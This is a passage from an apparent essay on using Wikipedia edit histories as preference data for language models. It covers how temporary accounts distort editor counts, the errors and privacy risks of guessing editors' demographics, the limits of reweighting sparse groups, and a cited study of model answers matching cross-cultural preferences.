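Counting individual editors has also become harder. A temporary account depends on a browser cookie that expires three months after the first edit, and each browser or device gets its own account. Someone who edits on a phone and a laptop for a year could appear to be eight people. That weakens any limit on one person's influence and any rule that requires several editors to agree. But the account stays the same if the IP address changes during those three months, which makes self-reverts easier to recognise.

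A builder could try to guess an editor's gender from their username, or their country from the topics and times of their edits. Suppose that 14% of editors are women and a program guesses correctly for 90% of both women and men. About 41% of the accounts it identified as women's would belong to men, so giving those accounts more weight would also increase the influence of many men. More accurate guesses would threaten privacy, because a list of editors' likely countries could expose some of the people that temporary accounts were meant to protect. Companies can ask hired raters for this information, although Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include such detailed demographics.

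Weighting can't add the judgements of people who never edited. If a group made no decisions, w_g is zero and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. If it made very few, a handful of people have to represent the rest of the group. In the 2018 survey, 0.7% of contributors lived in Africa. If they also made 0.7% of the decisions, giving them 14% of the influence would require counting each decision 20 times. Those decisions would still come from people who chose to edit Wikipedia, who might judge a text differently from their neighbours.

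The texts that those neighbours would prefer may not exist either. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries which chatbot answers they preferred, and compared their choices with answers from 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values, so raters who wanted one usually couldn't choose it. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

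A builder could do the same for Wikipedia by commissioning new versions of disputed passages and asking people who don't edit it to compare them. But the builder would then have to hire raters, the expense that free edit data was supposed to avoid.
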